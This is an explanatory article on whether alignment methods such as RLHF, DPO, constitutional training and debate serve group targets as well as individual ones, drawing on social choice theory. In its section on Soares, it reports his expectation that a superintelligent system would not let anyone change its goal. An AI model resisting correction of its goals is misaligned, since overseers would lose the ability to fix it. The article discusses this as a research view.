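# Do AI alignment techniques work equally well for individual and group targets?

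## The techniques and the two kinds of target

AI alignment is the work of getting a system to act in accordance with what people intend, prefer or value. For large language models, the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, most of this work happens after the model has learned to write, through a handful of training methods that move its behaviour towards a standard called the alignment target. The target may be one person's preferences, a written list of principles or the views of a population. Researchers often describe the methods as independent of the target, meaning that whoever runs the training picks a target and uses the method to train the model towards it. This is most plausible when the target is a single person's wishes. A group whose members disagree is a harder case, because somebody first has to decide what counts as the group's wishes.

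### The standard training process

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The pretrained model has wide knowledge but only continues text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B was prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to state governors, gambling law and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

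OpenAI published the best-known recipe for that further training with InstructGPT, a model it built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three steps. In the first, people write good responses to prompts and the model learns to imitate them, so that it answers prompts instead of just continuing the text. The resulting model is called the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, which here are responses. The last step measures how far the model has moved from the reference policy.

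The second step builds a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The function is learned from the judgements of annotators, people who evaluate model outputs to produce training data. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, over some 33,000 prompts, and each ranking was split into pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had earlier learned rewards from such pairs to train simulated robots and game-playing agents. A person watched two clips of a second or two each and chose the better one, and about an hour of these choices taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The paper's formal set-up has one human overseer, whose preferences define the goal.

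To get from choices to scores, the recipe assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The left-hand side is the chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 for $y_1$ gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

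Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, it minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the preferred response scores 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points below. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the formula treats annotators as interchangeable, so disagreement between two people has the same effect as one person choosing inconsistently.

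The third step is policy optimisation. Reinforcement learning (generate a response, score it, adjust) makes the model more likely to produce responses with high scores. Left unchecked, the search would drift into odd text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, so the objective subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

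KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It takes the ratio of each response's probability under the new model to its probability under the reference policy, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the new model's own responses. It is zero when the two agree. Here $\beta$ multiplies the penalty, so a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to where it started. Halpern and colleagues multiply the penalty by $1/\beta$ instead, so a large $\beta$ has the opposite effect.

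The objective has an exact solution, if one ignores the limits of any actual network:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy therefore takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Take two responses that were equally likely at the start and whose scores differ by 1. With $\beta = 1$ the better one ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and with $\beta = 0.1$ about 22,000 times.

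The recipe did very well by its own measure, which was annotators' preferences. Annotators preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's output to that of the equally large GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3. Developers have since added much to the recipe. Lambert describes preference training as one of three parts of post-training, alongside instruction tuning (the imitation step) and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Disagreement between people has little bearing on whether a mathematical answer is right, but it matters for the preference stage, which in Lambert's account deals largely with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

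### Three other techniques

Direct preference optimisation needs no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) inverts the exact solution above. If $\pi$ is the best policy for some reward, then that reward must equal $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so the extra term cancels and the language model can serve as the reward model. Substituting this expression into the loss for $r$ gives a loss for the policy, which ordinary training on the same comparisons can minimise without reinforcement learning. In the paper's tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method matched or beat reinforcement learning with a separate reward model on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

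Constitutional training replaces many of the human choices between responses with written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a harmful request (such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi), criticise its answer using a principle drawn at random from a list, and rewrite it. They then trained the model on the rewrites. In a second stage, a model picked which of two responses better met a principle. They used these picks to train a preference model, their name for a reward model, and then did reinforcement learning as usual. Around ten principles replaced all human labels for harmlessness, though people still labelled responses for helpfulness.

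Scalable oversight is meant for cases where annotators can no longer tell which response is better because the model is more capable than they are. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the field as the search for protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one, and lists debate, self-critique and prover-verifier games among the proposals. In a debate, models argue for and against an answer, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides after seeing the arguments. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge's verdict serves as a reward label, so a debate can be used in the same training loop as an annotator's comparison.

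### One request, several targets

An individual target is an alignment target defined by one person's views. Suppose that person is Ana, who thinks parents should leave teenagers' phones alone, and a parent asks an AI, "My daughter is 14 and hides her phone from me. Should I look through it while she's asleep?" A well-aligned answer is one Ana would endorse, and in principle one can ask her whether she does.

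A group target is an alignment target defined by the views of several people, who may disagree. For example, in a group of a hundred parents, seventy might side with Ana while thirty think a parent ought to check. The scores below are invented and show, from 0 to 10, how satisfied each parent would be with each response.

| Response | 70 parents who put privacy first | 30 parents who put checking first | Average of all 100 | Worse-off subgroup |
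|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the phone alone | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | 2 |
| Ask her to go through it with you | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Check it tonight | 1 | 9 | 3.4 | 1 |

Everything about the group's opinions is now known, and the right answer still depends on which group target the developer has chosen. The main candidates are these:

- Highest average satisfaction. The model advises leaving the phone alone, and the thirty are left with a 2.
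- The best outcome for the worst-off subgroup. The model suggests going through the phone together.
- Matching the population's distribution of answers. Asked many times, the model says "leave it alone" in 70% of its replies and "check it" in 30%. It never suggests looking together, the one response that everybody finds tolerable, because that is nobody's first choice.
- Showing the range of reasonable views. One reply sets out all three courses and the case for each.
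- Being steerable to each view. The model takes the privacy side or the checking side according to which one the user, or the company that runs the service, has selected.

The average and the worst-off targets are two ends of one scale. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, write $j_i$ for the satisfaction of person $i$ in a group of $n$ and combine the scores with a family of welfare functions from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions:

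$$w_\alpha = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} j_i^{\,1-\alpha}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} \quad (\alpha \ge 0,\ \alpha \ne 1), \qquad w_1 = \sqrt[n]{\textstyle\prod_{i} j_i}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly the function penalizes inequality. At $\alpha = 0$ the function is the plain average, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the score of the worst-off person. To protect the worst-off subgroup, one can replace individual scores with subgroup averages. For the hundred parents, "leave the phone alone" wins by 6.4 to 6.0 at $\alpha = 0.5$ but loses by 5.7 to 6.0 at $\alpha = 1$, even though no parent has changed their mind. The arithmetic also assumes that one parent's 6 means the same as another's, which Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge may be false. They also warn that purely average-based functions give fanatics too much influence.

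They argue that once a developer has chosen the people and the function, only ordinary reward maximisation remains, which existing techniques can carry out. That is plausible for any target that assigns one number to each response. Matching a distribution, showing a range and being steerable do not obviously have this form, since each describes a pattern in how the model behaves.

### Three definitions of pluralism

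Sorensen and colleagues define these patterns as three kinds of pluralism in a model $M$ that responds to a query $x$ with $y$.

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is "suggestive, but inconclusive", or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Developers may add other restrictions, for example for safety. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of query–answer pairs in which the answer is reasonable, the window for a query $x$ is $W(x) = \{y : (x,y) \in \mathcal{R}\}$. A model $M$ is Overton-pluralistic if $M(x) = W(x)$, that is, if it presents every reasonable answer. A single response qualifies if it synthesises the whole set.

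Steerable pluralism is defined relative to a set $A$ of attributes, such as values, schools of thought or the outlook of people who share a culture. A model is steerably pluralistic with respect to $A$ if, given a query $x$ and an attribute $a$ in $A$, its response $M(x,a)$ faithfully reflects $a$, meaning that it is consistent with $a$ or follows from it.

A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population $G$ if, for a given prompt $x$, it is as likely to give any response $y$ as $G$ is. This means $P_M(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x)$.

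An Overton-pluralistic model can slide into false balance if someone sets the Overton window badly. Steering requires deciding which attributes to allow, and a broad attribute can produce stereotypes of the people it names. A distributionally pluralistic model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. It also needs a population to match, and the right one is far from obvious for a general assistant such as ChatGPT. The definitions can also conflict. On the phone question, an Overton-pluralistic model gives much the same three-part reply every time, while a distributionally pluralistic one gives a short verdict that varies between replies.

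A definition of this kind is incomplete until it names the people concerned. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a hypothetical yes-or-no question and two groups of equal size. In one group 80% choose option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still reproduces the overall 50–50 split. Matching the population and matching each subgroup are therefore different targets, even when both draw on the same survey. Wu and Bodhwani also distinguish pluralism from personalisation, which tailors responses to a particular user. Personalisation has a separate individual target for each user, and success at it does not show that the model represents disagreement in the wider population.

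### One model, one set of defaults

Much of this would have little practical importance if every parent had a separate model. In practice, a company trains one model with one set of default behaviours and offers it to people who disagree, so Ana and the parents who would check the phone get their answer from the same system. Bai and colleagues observe that a developer cannot avoid choosing some set of principles, even if they stay hidden or implicit. They chose their own for research, "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way", and thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them.

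Such defaults can come from a narrow set of people, as they did with InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors were mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia, that they agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and that most comparisons had only one labeller because of cost. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and settled the edge cases, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. There is some evidence that the model did not learn only these particular contractors' preferences. People who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, and reward models predicted the choices of annotators outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for those inside it. But these new annotators came from the same vendors, so the results are weak evidence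 about people with other backgrounds.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that no one can train a system that is aligned to everyone's preferences at once, or whose trade-offs everyone would endorse. They did not think the average annotator was always the right target, and suggested that for text that mainly affects a minority group, the preferences of annotators from that group might deserve more weight. They also proposed models that different groups could set to their own preferences, but noted that such a model might still affect people outside the group that chose its settings.

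## What it means for a technique to be target-agnostic

To call a technique target-agnostic is to claim that it works equally well whatever or whoever the target is. The claim bundles three properties, and a technique can have one of them without the others:

- In the procedural sense, a technique is target-agnostic if it runs unchanged on data from a group. The developer keeps the same code, the same loss and the same kind of label when annotators disagree.
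- In the performance sense, it is target-agnostic if it reaches a group target as reliably as an individual one.
- In the neutrality sense, it is target-agnostic if it leaves the choice among targets to its user and does not make that choice itself.

These differ in the example of the hundred parents with the phone question. Suppose a developer asks each parent to compare all three pairs of responses, and trains a reward model on the 300 answers. Seventy parents rank leaving the phone alone first, going through it together second and checking it last. The other thirty rank them in the reverse order. The scores that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss are about 0.58 for leaving it alone, 0 for going through it together and −0.58 for checking it, so policy optimisation moves the model towards "leave the phone alone".

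The technique is target-agnostic in the procedural sense, because the developer would have used the same procedure on Ana's comparisons. But if the developer wanted the best outcome for the worse-off subgroup, the technique is not target-agnostic in the performance sense. Training on Ana's comparisons would have produced the answer Ana wanted, whereas the group's comparisons produced a model that favours the response that leaves thirty parents with a 2 out of 10, when the right response is to go through the phone together. The technique is not target-agnostic in the neutrality sense either. The developer never specified which group target to use, and the loss determined it by ranking responses by how often they beat an alternative (their Borda score). Nothing in the training run would have alerted the developer to this, since the loss treats disagreement the same way as inconsistency.

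A technique can also fail in the procedural sense and do better on neutrality. A training method that required its user to set the inequality parameter $\alpha$ of the welfare functions would need new code, but the user would choose the value knowingly.

### The argument in three premises

The argument that a technique works as well for groups as for individuals needs three premises:

1. The technique takes its target as an input.
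2. The format of that input can express a group target.
3. How well the technique works does not depend on whose target it is or what it contains.

If all three are true, a group target is just one more input. The premises need different kinds of evidence against them.

Premise 1 is false if anything besides the input determines part of the target. This happens in the phone example, where the developer supplied comparisons and the loss determined how to combine them.

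Premise 2 is false if the format cannot express some group target. If the format is a reward function, a mathematician can prove that no function expresses a particular target. Such a proof is harder to find for written principles, because almost any target can be stated in a sentence. It is less certain that the model will do what the sentence asks.

Premise 3 is false if the same technique, with the same model and the same effort, succeeds for one target and does worse for another. Only experiments can show this. The two targets could belong to two individuals, so premise 3 could be false even if groups pose no special problem.

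### The case for separating the technique from the target

The usual support for these premises is a division of labour. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, splits the alignment problem into a technical part (how to encode values in an agent so that it reliably does what it ought to do) and a normative part (what values to encode). He sets out this split in order to question it. He uses "simple thesis" for the view that researchers can solve the technical part first and load whatever values they like afterwards. He adds that some who hold this view also assume that the philosophical questions can wait.

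The division is useful in practice because engineers can test whether a training method moves a model towards a list of principles without first agreeing that the principles are right. Bai and colleagues worked this way on constitutional training. It also helps that most technical discussion of alignment concerns one person and one agent, as Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) observe in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*. In that setting premise 2 looks almost trivial, since the target is whatever that person wants.

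Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, writes in *alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all* (2023) that most of the alignment problem seems to him to lie in pointing powerful cognition at anything at all, and much less of it in deciding what to point it at. He expects the first artificial minds to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" of interconnected parts, with no separate "goal slot" where developers could put the right goal. Their eventual behaviour would depend on how they resolve their own internal tensions. He thinks the hard part is building a mind that has anything like a stable goal slot. He also thinks a superintelligent system would eventually organise itself around one goal, but by then it would not let anyone change that goal.

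His illustration is the diamond maximiser, the problem of building an AI that pursues diamonds and nothing else. People often respond with training schemes that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts, which he thinks misses the point. He uses diamonds because specifying them doesn't require settling any question of ethics or representation. If researchers can't aim a system even at diamonds, working out how to average the wishes of a hundred parents looks premature. A commenter on *[Article review] Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, a forum post about Gabriel's paper, similarly expected most of the difficulty to lie in specifying or finding values at all, leaving little to choose about how to aggregate them. Another commenter compared worrying about how to share AI's benefits to buying a pizza cutter for a pizza that may never arrive.

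This is a reasonable argument about what to work on first, but it does not establish any of the three premises. Someone can believe that aiming comes first and also that a group target will be much harder to hit than diamonds. Soares's picture counts against premise 1, because if training produces a tangle with no separate place for a goal, the developer's intended target is only one of the things that determine how the system behaves. He was writing about systems far more powerful than today's assistants, and he offers the post to clarify his view, not to argue for it.

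### Do the methods favour some moral theories?

Gabriel doubts the simple thesis because he thinks the methods may influence which values developers can encode. He concentrates on reinforcement learning, which maximises total reward over time. Act utilitarianism, which tells people to do whatever creates the most happiness, also maximises a total over time, so he expects it to be easier to encode than its rivals. He gives three examples of theories that fit less well. Satisficing theories ask only that people have *enough* of certain goods. Theories of rights limit what anyone may do to a person, however much others would gain. Kantian and contractualist theories require an agent to understand what a reason is and to put its reasons to a hypothetical test.

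In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment*, Gabriel said that most technologies are not "value agnostic", but that much of his account was conjecture because nobody had really tried to build full utilitarian or Kantian agents.

A later proof supports him on satisficing and rights. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider an agent that receives $k$ separate rewards, which one can read as the satisfaction of $k$ people or subgroups. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the total reward of type $i$ to expect from policy $\pi$, and suppose some rule ranks policies by their values of $J_1, \dots, J_k$. Skalse and Abate ask when a single reward function can reproduce that ranking. They restrict themselves to Markovian rewards, the standard kind, which depend only on the current state and action and ignore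 what happened earlier. If any such function exists, then a weighted sum of the original rewards will also do the job:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, R_i(s,a)$$

This covers the utilitarian target, where all the weights are equal. It rules out ranking policies by how well their worst-off person does, by how many people reach a threshold (close to satisficing), or by one person's reward provided another's stays above a floor (close to a right). There are trivial exceptions, such as when the same person is worst off under every policy.

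The phone question shows why the worst-off target fails. Suppose a model replies "leave it alone" half the time and "check it tonight" the other half. The privacy parents get 5 on average and the checking parents 5.5, so the worse-off subgroup gets 5. If the model always gave the first reply, the worse-off subgroup would get 2, and if it always gave the second, 1. The worst-off target therefore ranks the mixed model above the other two. No single reward can do that, because the mixed model's expected reward always lies between those of the other two.

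Skalse and Abate compare their result to a theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that each member of a group, and the group as a whole, ranks gambles by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Harsanyi showed that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Using one ordinary reward function for a group is therefore not target-agnostic in the neutrality sense, because the developer accepts a broadly utilitarian way of combining the members' utilities, whether or not anybody argued for it.

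How much this matters in practice depends on what counts as expressing a target. If a reward only has to make the target policy the best one, then a suitable reward exists for any fixed policy that always does the same thing in the same situation. For the hundred parents, a reward that ranks going through the phone together highest would be enough. Skalse and Abate reject this weaker standard because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. Their set-up also leaves out the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. With that penalty, the exact solution for language models can give any distribution $p$ over answers that the reference policy could produce, if the developer sets $r = \beta \log(p/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. But this reward depends on the reference policy and on $\beta$, and the developer must already know $p$ to calculate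 it. Annotators who say which of two responses they prefer don't supply $p$.

Individual targets can hit the same limit. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) concerns a single person, Alice, who wants to convey a task to an agent. For each of the three ways of defining a task that the paper considers, it proves that some tasks have no Markov reward function that captures them. So whether a target can be expressed depends on its form, and involving several people does not by itself make it inexpressible. Group targets are more likely to hit the limit because people naturally want worst-off rules and thresholds when several of them have a stake. Skalse and Abate also outline specialised algorithms for objectives that a single reward cannot express, so premise 2 is false of ordinary reward maximisation but may hold for other methods.

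Gabriel's Kantian example is more dated, because he wrote in 2020 that handling reasons went well beyond most existing artificial agents, whereas current language models can at least write reasons out. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) used this ability to train a small model, Qwen-3-4B, towards three moral theories in turn. They took 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed about which of two actions was better. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned through each dilemma as a utilitarian, as a deontologist (someone who judges actions by duties and prohibitions) and as a virtue ethicist, and picked an action each time. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the small model for picking the theory's action and for reasoning in the theory's manner.

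An and Du tested the training on unseen dilemmas, scoring how far the model's choices leaned towards each of the three ethical theories, with the scores adding up to one. Training towards utilitarianism raised the utilitarian score by 0.757, and training towards deontology raised the deontological score by 0.450. Training towards virtue ethics had little effect, which they attribute to the base model already leaning that way, with a score of 0.586.

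So one pipeline gave three quite different results, which is some evidence against premise 3. Gabriel would predict the order of the first two, but his explanation probably isn't the right one here, because An and Du define every theory by the list of actions it approves, so deontology and utilitarianism entered training in the same form. The scoring may account for part of the gap. On the evaluation dilemmas, the deontological and virtue labels approve the first of the two actions in 74.7% and 71.5% of cases, and the utilitarian labels in 58.5%. Since a higher score for one theory lowers the others, a theory whose choices resemble another's is less able to score well above it. The experiment also did not test the feature of rights that worried Gabriel most, that an agent should respect them reliably while it optimises for something else. He noted that the most promising method, constrained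 optimisation, needs a full statement of the constraints in advance and tends to respect them only approximately.

### Easier and harder targets

Juggins (2025), in *How to specify an alignment target*, finds the division between the technical and normative parts of alignment unsatisfying, partly because "some targets are more practical to implement than others". He does not compare any targets to support this claim, but his account of how developers build a target is more informative. They start with a high-level idea, such as helpfulness, and may write a detailed specification of it. Then they make a trainable encoding, the version used in training.

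One of Juggins's examples is a helpful and harmless assistant that Anthropic trained on human feedback. Anthropic wrote no specification, so the encoding determined what "helpful" meant. It consisted of crowdworkers' rankings, earlier training of the preference model on material from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits, and a prompt that described the desired behaviour. Juggins adds that the preference model's original pretraining data must have affected how it interpreted the rankings, though nobody selected the data for that purpose. He leaves such implicit influences out of the target because otherwise the entire training process would count as part of it. This is sensible, but the influences he leaves out are the ones that make premise 1 false.

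The most concrete reason to expect some targets to be harder is the data they require. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt et al., 2021) notes that the cost and reliability of the relevant data vary by target, which affects what techniques are feasible. One labeller per comparison, as in most of InstructGPT's data, is enough if the labeller is Ana and the target is Ana's preferences. But one labeller can't show that thirty parents in a hundred disagree with the rest. Finding this out requires paying for more labels per question, from people who represent the group.

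In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, a manuscript that had not yet gone through peer review, Dung argues that even general findings about techniques depend on the target. Suppose that long, nuanced answers often help people more than their ratings suggest, because such answers take effort to read. Someone who holds this view of helpfulness will conclude that training on ratings aligns models less well than its developers report. Researchers could state their results conditionally, as "this method works if crowdworkers' ratings define helpfulness". Dung accepts that this might be possible in principle, but objects that researchers seldom do it. Even then, a result that is conditional on one target does not show that the method works for another, so a claim of target-agnosticism in the performance sense would need a test for each kind of target.

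LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, keeps a version of the division but denies that its parts are independent in practice. He treats AI systems as agents acting on behalf of others, whom economists call principals. Misalignment can come from a badly specified objective, from principals being unable to see what the system is doing, or from conflict among the principals. Fixing one of these problems does not guarantee improvement in the others. For example, a system can perform almost perfectly and be fully transparent but still serve one group at another's expense.

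### Three grades of transfer

A technique that fails one of these tests may need only a small repair. How much of it survives the move from an individual target to a group target falls into three grades:

- *Reused unchanged.* The procedure, the loss and the data format stay the same, and only the people who supply the data change. OpenAI's single reward model for all of InstructGPT's contractors is an example.
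- *Modified.* The main structure stays, but the developer changes one or more components. Training a separate reward model for each subgroup and optimising the lowest of their scores would count, because it keeps reward modelling and reinforcement learning and changes the step between them.
- *Replaced.* The group target needs an objective or a procedure with no counterpart in the individual version. If a model has to match a population's distribution of answers, for example, a developer might drop comparisons altogether and train it directly on survey percentages.

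A grade applies to a technique and a target together, since the same reward model might need no change for one group target and a new component for another. The grade describes only how much adaptation is needed, so it corresponds to the procedural sense and doesn't settle performance or neutrality. With the hundred parents, reusing the reward model unchanged led the developer who cared about the worse-off subgroup to the wrong response. Suppose the developer instead trains a separate reward model for each subgroup. The privacy parents' model gives 1 to leaving the phone alone, 0 to going through it together and −1 to checking it, while the checking parents' model gives −1, 0 and 1. The lowest scores are then −1, 0 and −1, so the developer chooses going through the phone together, which has the highest of the three. But to train the two models, the developer has to know which subgroup each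 parent belongs to, and the original 300 comparisons did not record that.

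## How a group's preferences differ from one person's

An alignment method built for one person can assume that her preferences rank the possible responses, that the strengths of those preferences can be compared on a single scale, that she has little reason to mislead a system that works only for her, and that nobody else has a say in what she wants. All four assumptions can be false for a group, even if the first two are true of every member.

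### Majority cycles

Suppose three parents rank the three responses to the phone question as follows:

- Parent 1: leave it alone, then go through it together, then check it.
- Parent 2: go through it together, then check it, then leave it alone.
- Parent 3: check it, then leave it alone, then go through it together.

Each parent's preferences are consistent, but the majority's are circular. When the parents vote on two responses at a time, leaving it alone beats going through it together, going through it together beats checking it, and checking it beats leaving it alone, each by 2–1. This is called a majority cycle, or a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described it.

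A reward model gives each response one score, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can reproduce a set of majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. In the nine comparisons that the three parents would supply, each response wins three times and loses three times, so the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when all three scores are equal. Policy optimisation then leaves the model at its reference policy, so its advice about the phone comes from its earlier training and the parents' preferences have no effect on it.

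A voting rule can break a cycle, but different rules break it in different places. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

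A majority prefers A to B (12–11), B to C (13–10) and C to A (15–8). The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant run-off voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B. The ranked pairs rule discards the narrowest majority, A over B, so B wins. Since the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda scores, a reward model trained on all these comparisons would favour C.

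In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any collection of individual rankings, of three or more options, into a consistent group ranking. He imposed two conditions. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. And the group's order of A and B must depend only on how its members order A and B, whatever they think of C. He proved that the only rules that satisfy both are dictatorships, where one fixed person's preferences always prevail.

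Most voting rules violate the second condition. In the example, the Borda count puts C above B, but without A on the list, B would have beaten C by 13 to 10. A reward model's order of two responses can likewise depend on which other responses the developer included in the comparisons.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, warn against reading Arrow's theorem as proof that direct public input is unworkable, because the properties a rule needs depend on the decision. They also note that preference training differs greatly from an election. Voters usually rank a fixed list of candidates, whereas each annotator sees a small sample from an unlimited range of responses, and the reward model has to score responses nobody has seen. A developer still has many usable rules, including probabilistic ones such as maximal lotteries, but must decide which of Arrow's conditions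 to drop.

### No common scale

Rankings leave out how strongly people feel. Adding up the strengths of people's preferences avoids cycles in the group's preferences, because totals can always be ranked, but it requires measuring everyone's preferences in a common unit.

Suppose two groups of equal size are evaluating two responses, x and y. Group 1 values x at 1 and y at 0, while group 2 values x at 0 and y at 0.8. The average is 0.5 for x and 0.4 for y, so x is the better choice. If group 2's numbers are doubled, it values y at 1.6 and the average for y rises to 0.8. This makes y the better choice, even though each group still ranks the responses in the same order.

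Doubling all of one person's scores does not change the preferences they describe. As *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes, a person's choices between gambles determine her utilities only up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. Ana's best response is therefore the same whether her satisfaction is scored out of 10 or out of 20. Doubling does change the result when there is a penalty for leaving the reference policy, but it has the same effect as halving $\beta$, which the developer chooses anyway. In a group, doubling one subgroup's scores doubles its weight in the average. Averaging therefore lacks a property that *Policy Aggregation* (2024) calls crucial for combining people's rewards, namely that rescaling someone's rewards does not change the result.

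Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 1 always means a 73% chance of being chosen, so members of group 1 choose x 73% of the time, while members of group 2 choose y 69% of the time. These percentages measure how consistently people choose, which may have little to do with how much they care, so they may not supply the missing unit. A parent who cares a great deal about the phone question but finds it hard might split 60–40, while a parent with a mild, settled opinion gives the same answer every time. If group 2 read the responses more carefully and chose y 83% of the time, its lead would double to 1.6 and the average would flip.

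The lack of a common unit for people's preferences matters more on some subjects than on others. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each participant in four datasets of human choices. On kidney allocation and charitable food distribution, people differed mostly in how strong their preferences were. On chatbot responses and trolley problems (dilemmas about whom to save), they disagreed about which option was better. Rescaling one person's preferences cannot overturn a choice on which everyone agrees, so the problem is worse for chatbots.

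### Strategic answers

People who know their answers will be pooled may have a reason to misreport them. In the 23-voter example, C beats B by one point under the Borda count. If two of the nine voters who rank B first, C second and A third pretend to rank C last, C loses two points and B wins.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this also happens with methods designed for annotators who disagree. In its setting, a person's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. Suppose two of the features are privacy and protection. Response a scores ½ on each, and response b scores ¾ on privacy and 0 on protection. One annotator puts a weight of 1 on privacy and 0 on protection, and the other does the reverse. If both are honest, a earns a total reward of 1 and b earns ¾, so a method that maximises the total chooses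 a and each annotator gets ½. But if the first annotator claims a weight of −1 on protection, the reported total for a falls to ½, the method chooses b, and that annotator's true reward rises to ¾. A similar lie works against a method that maximises the worse-off annotator's reward. In the worst case, one annotator can make the result of the total-maximising method almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care a great deal about a feature that nobody cares about.

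A method is strategyproof if no one can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total value to the annotators in the worst case. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof voting rule either lets one fixed voter decide or only ever chooses between two fixed options. For example, suppose every annotator has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and they all share a second choice worth nearly 1 to each. If one annotator decides, the total is about 1, whereas the shared second choice would have given nearly $k$.

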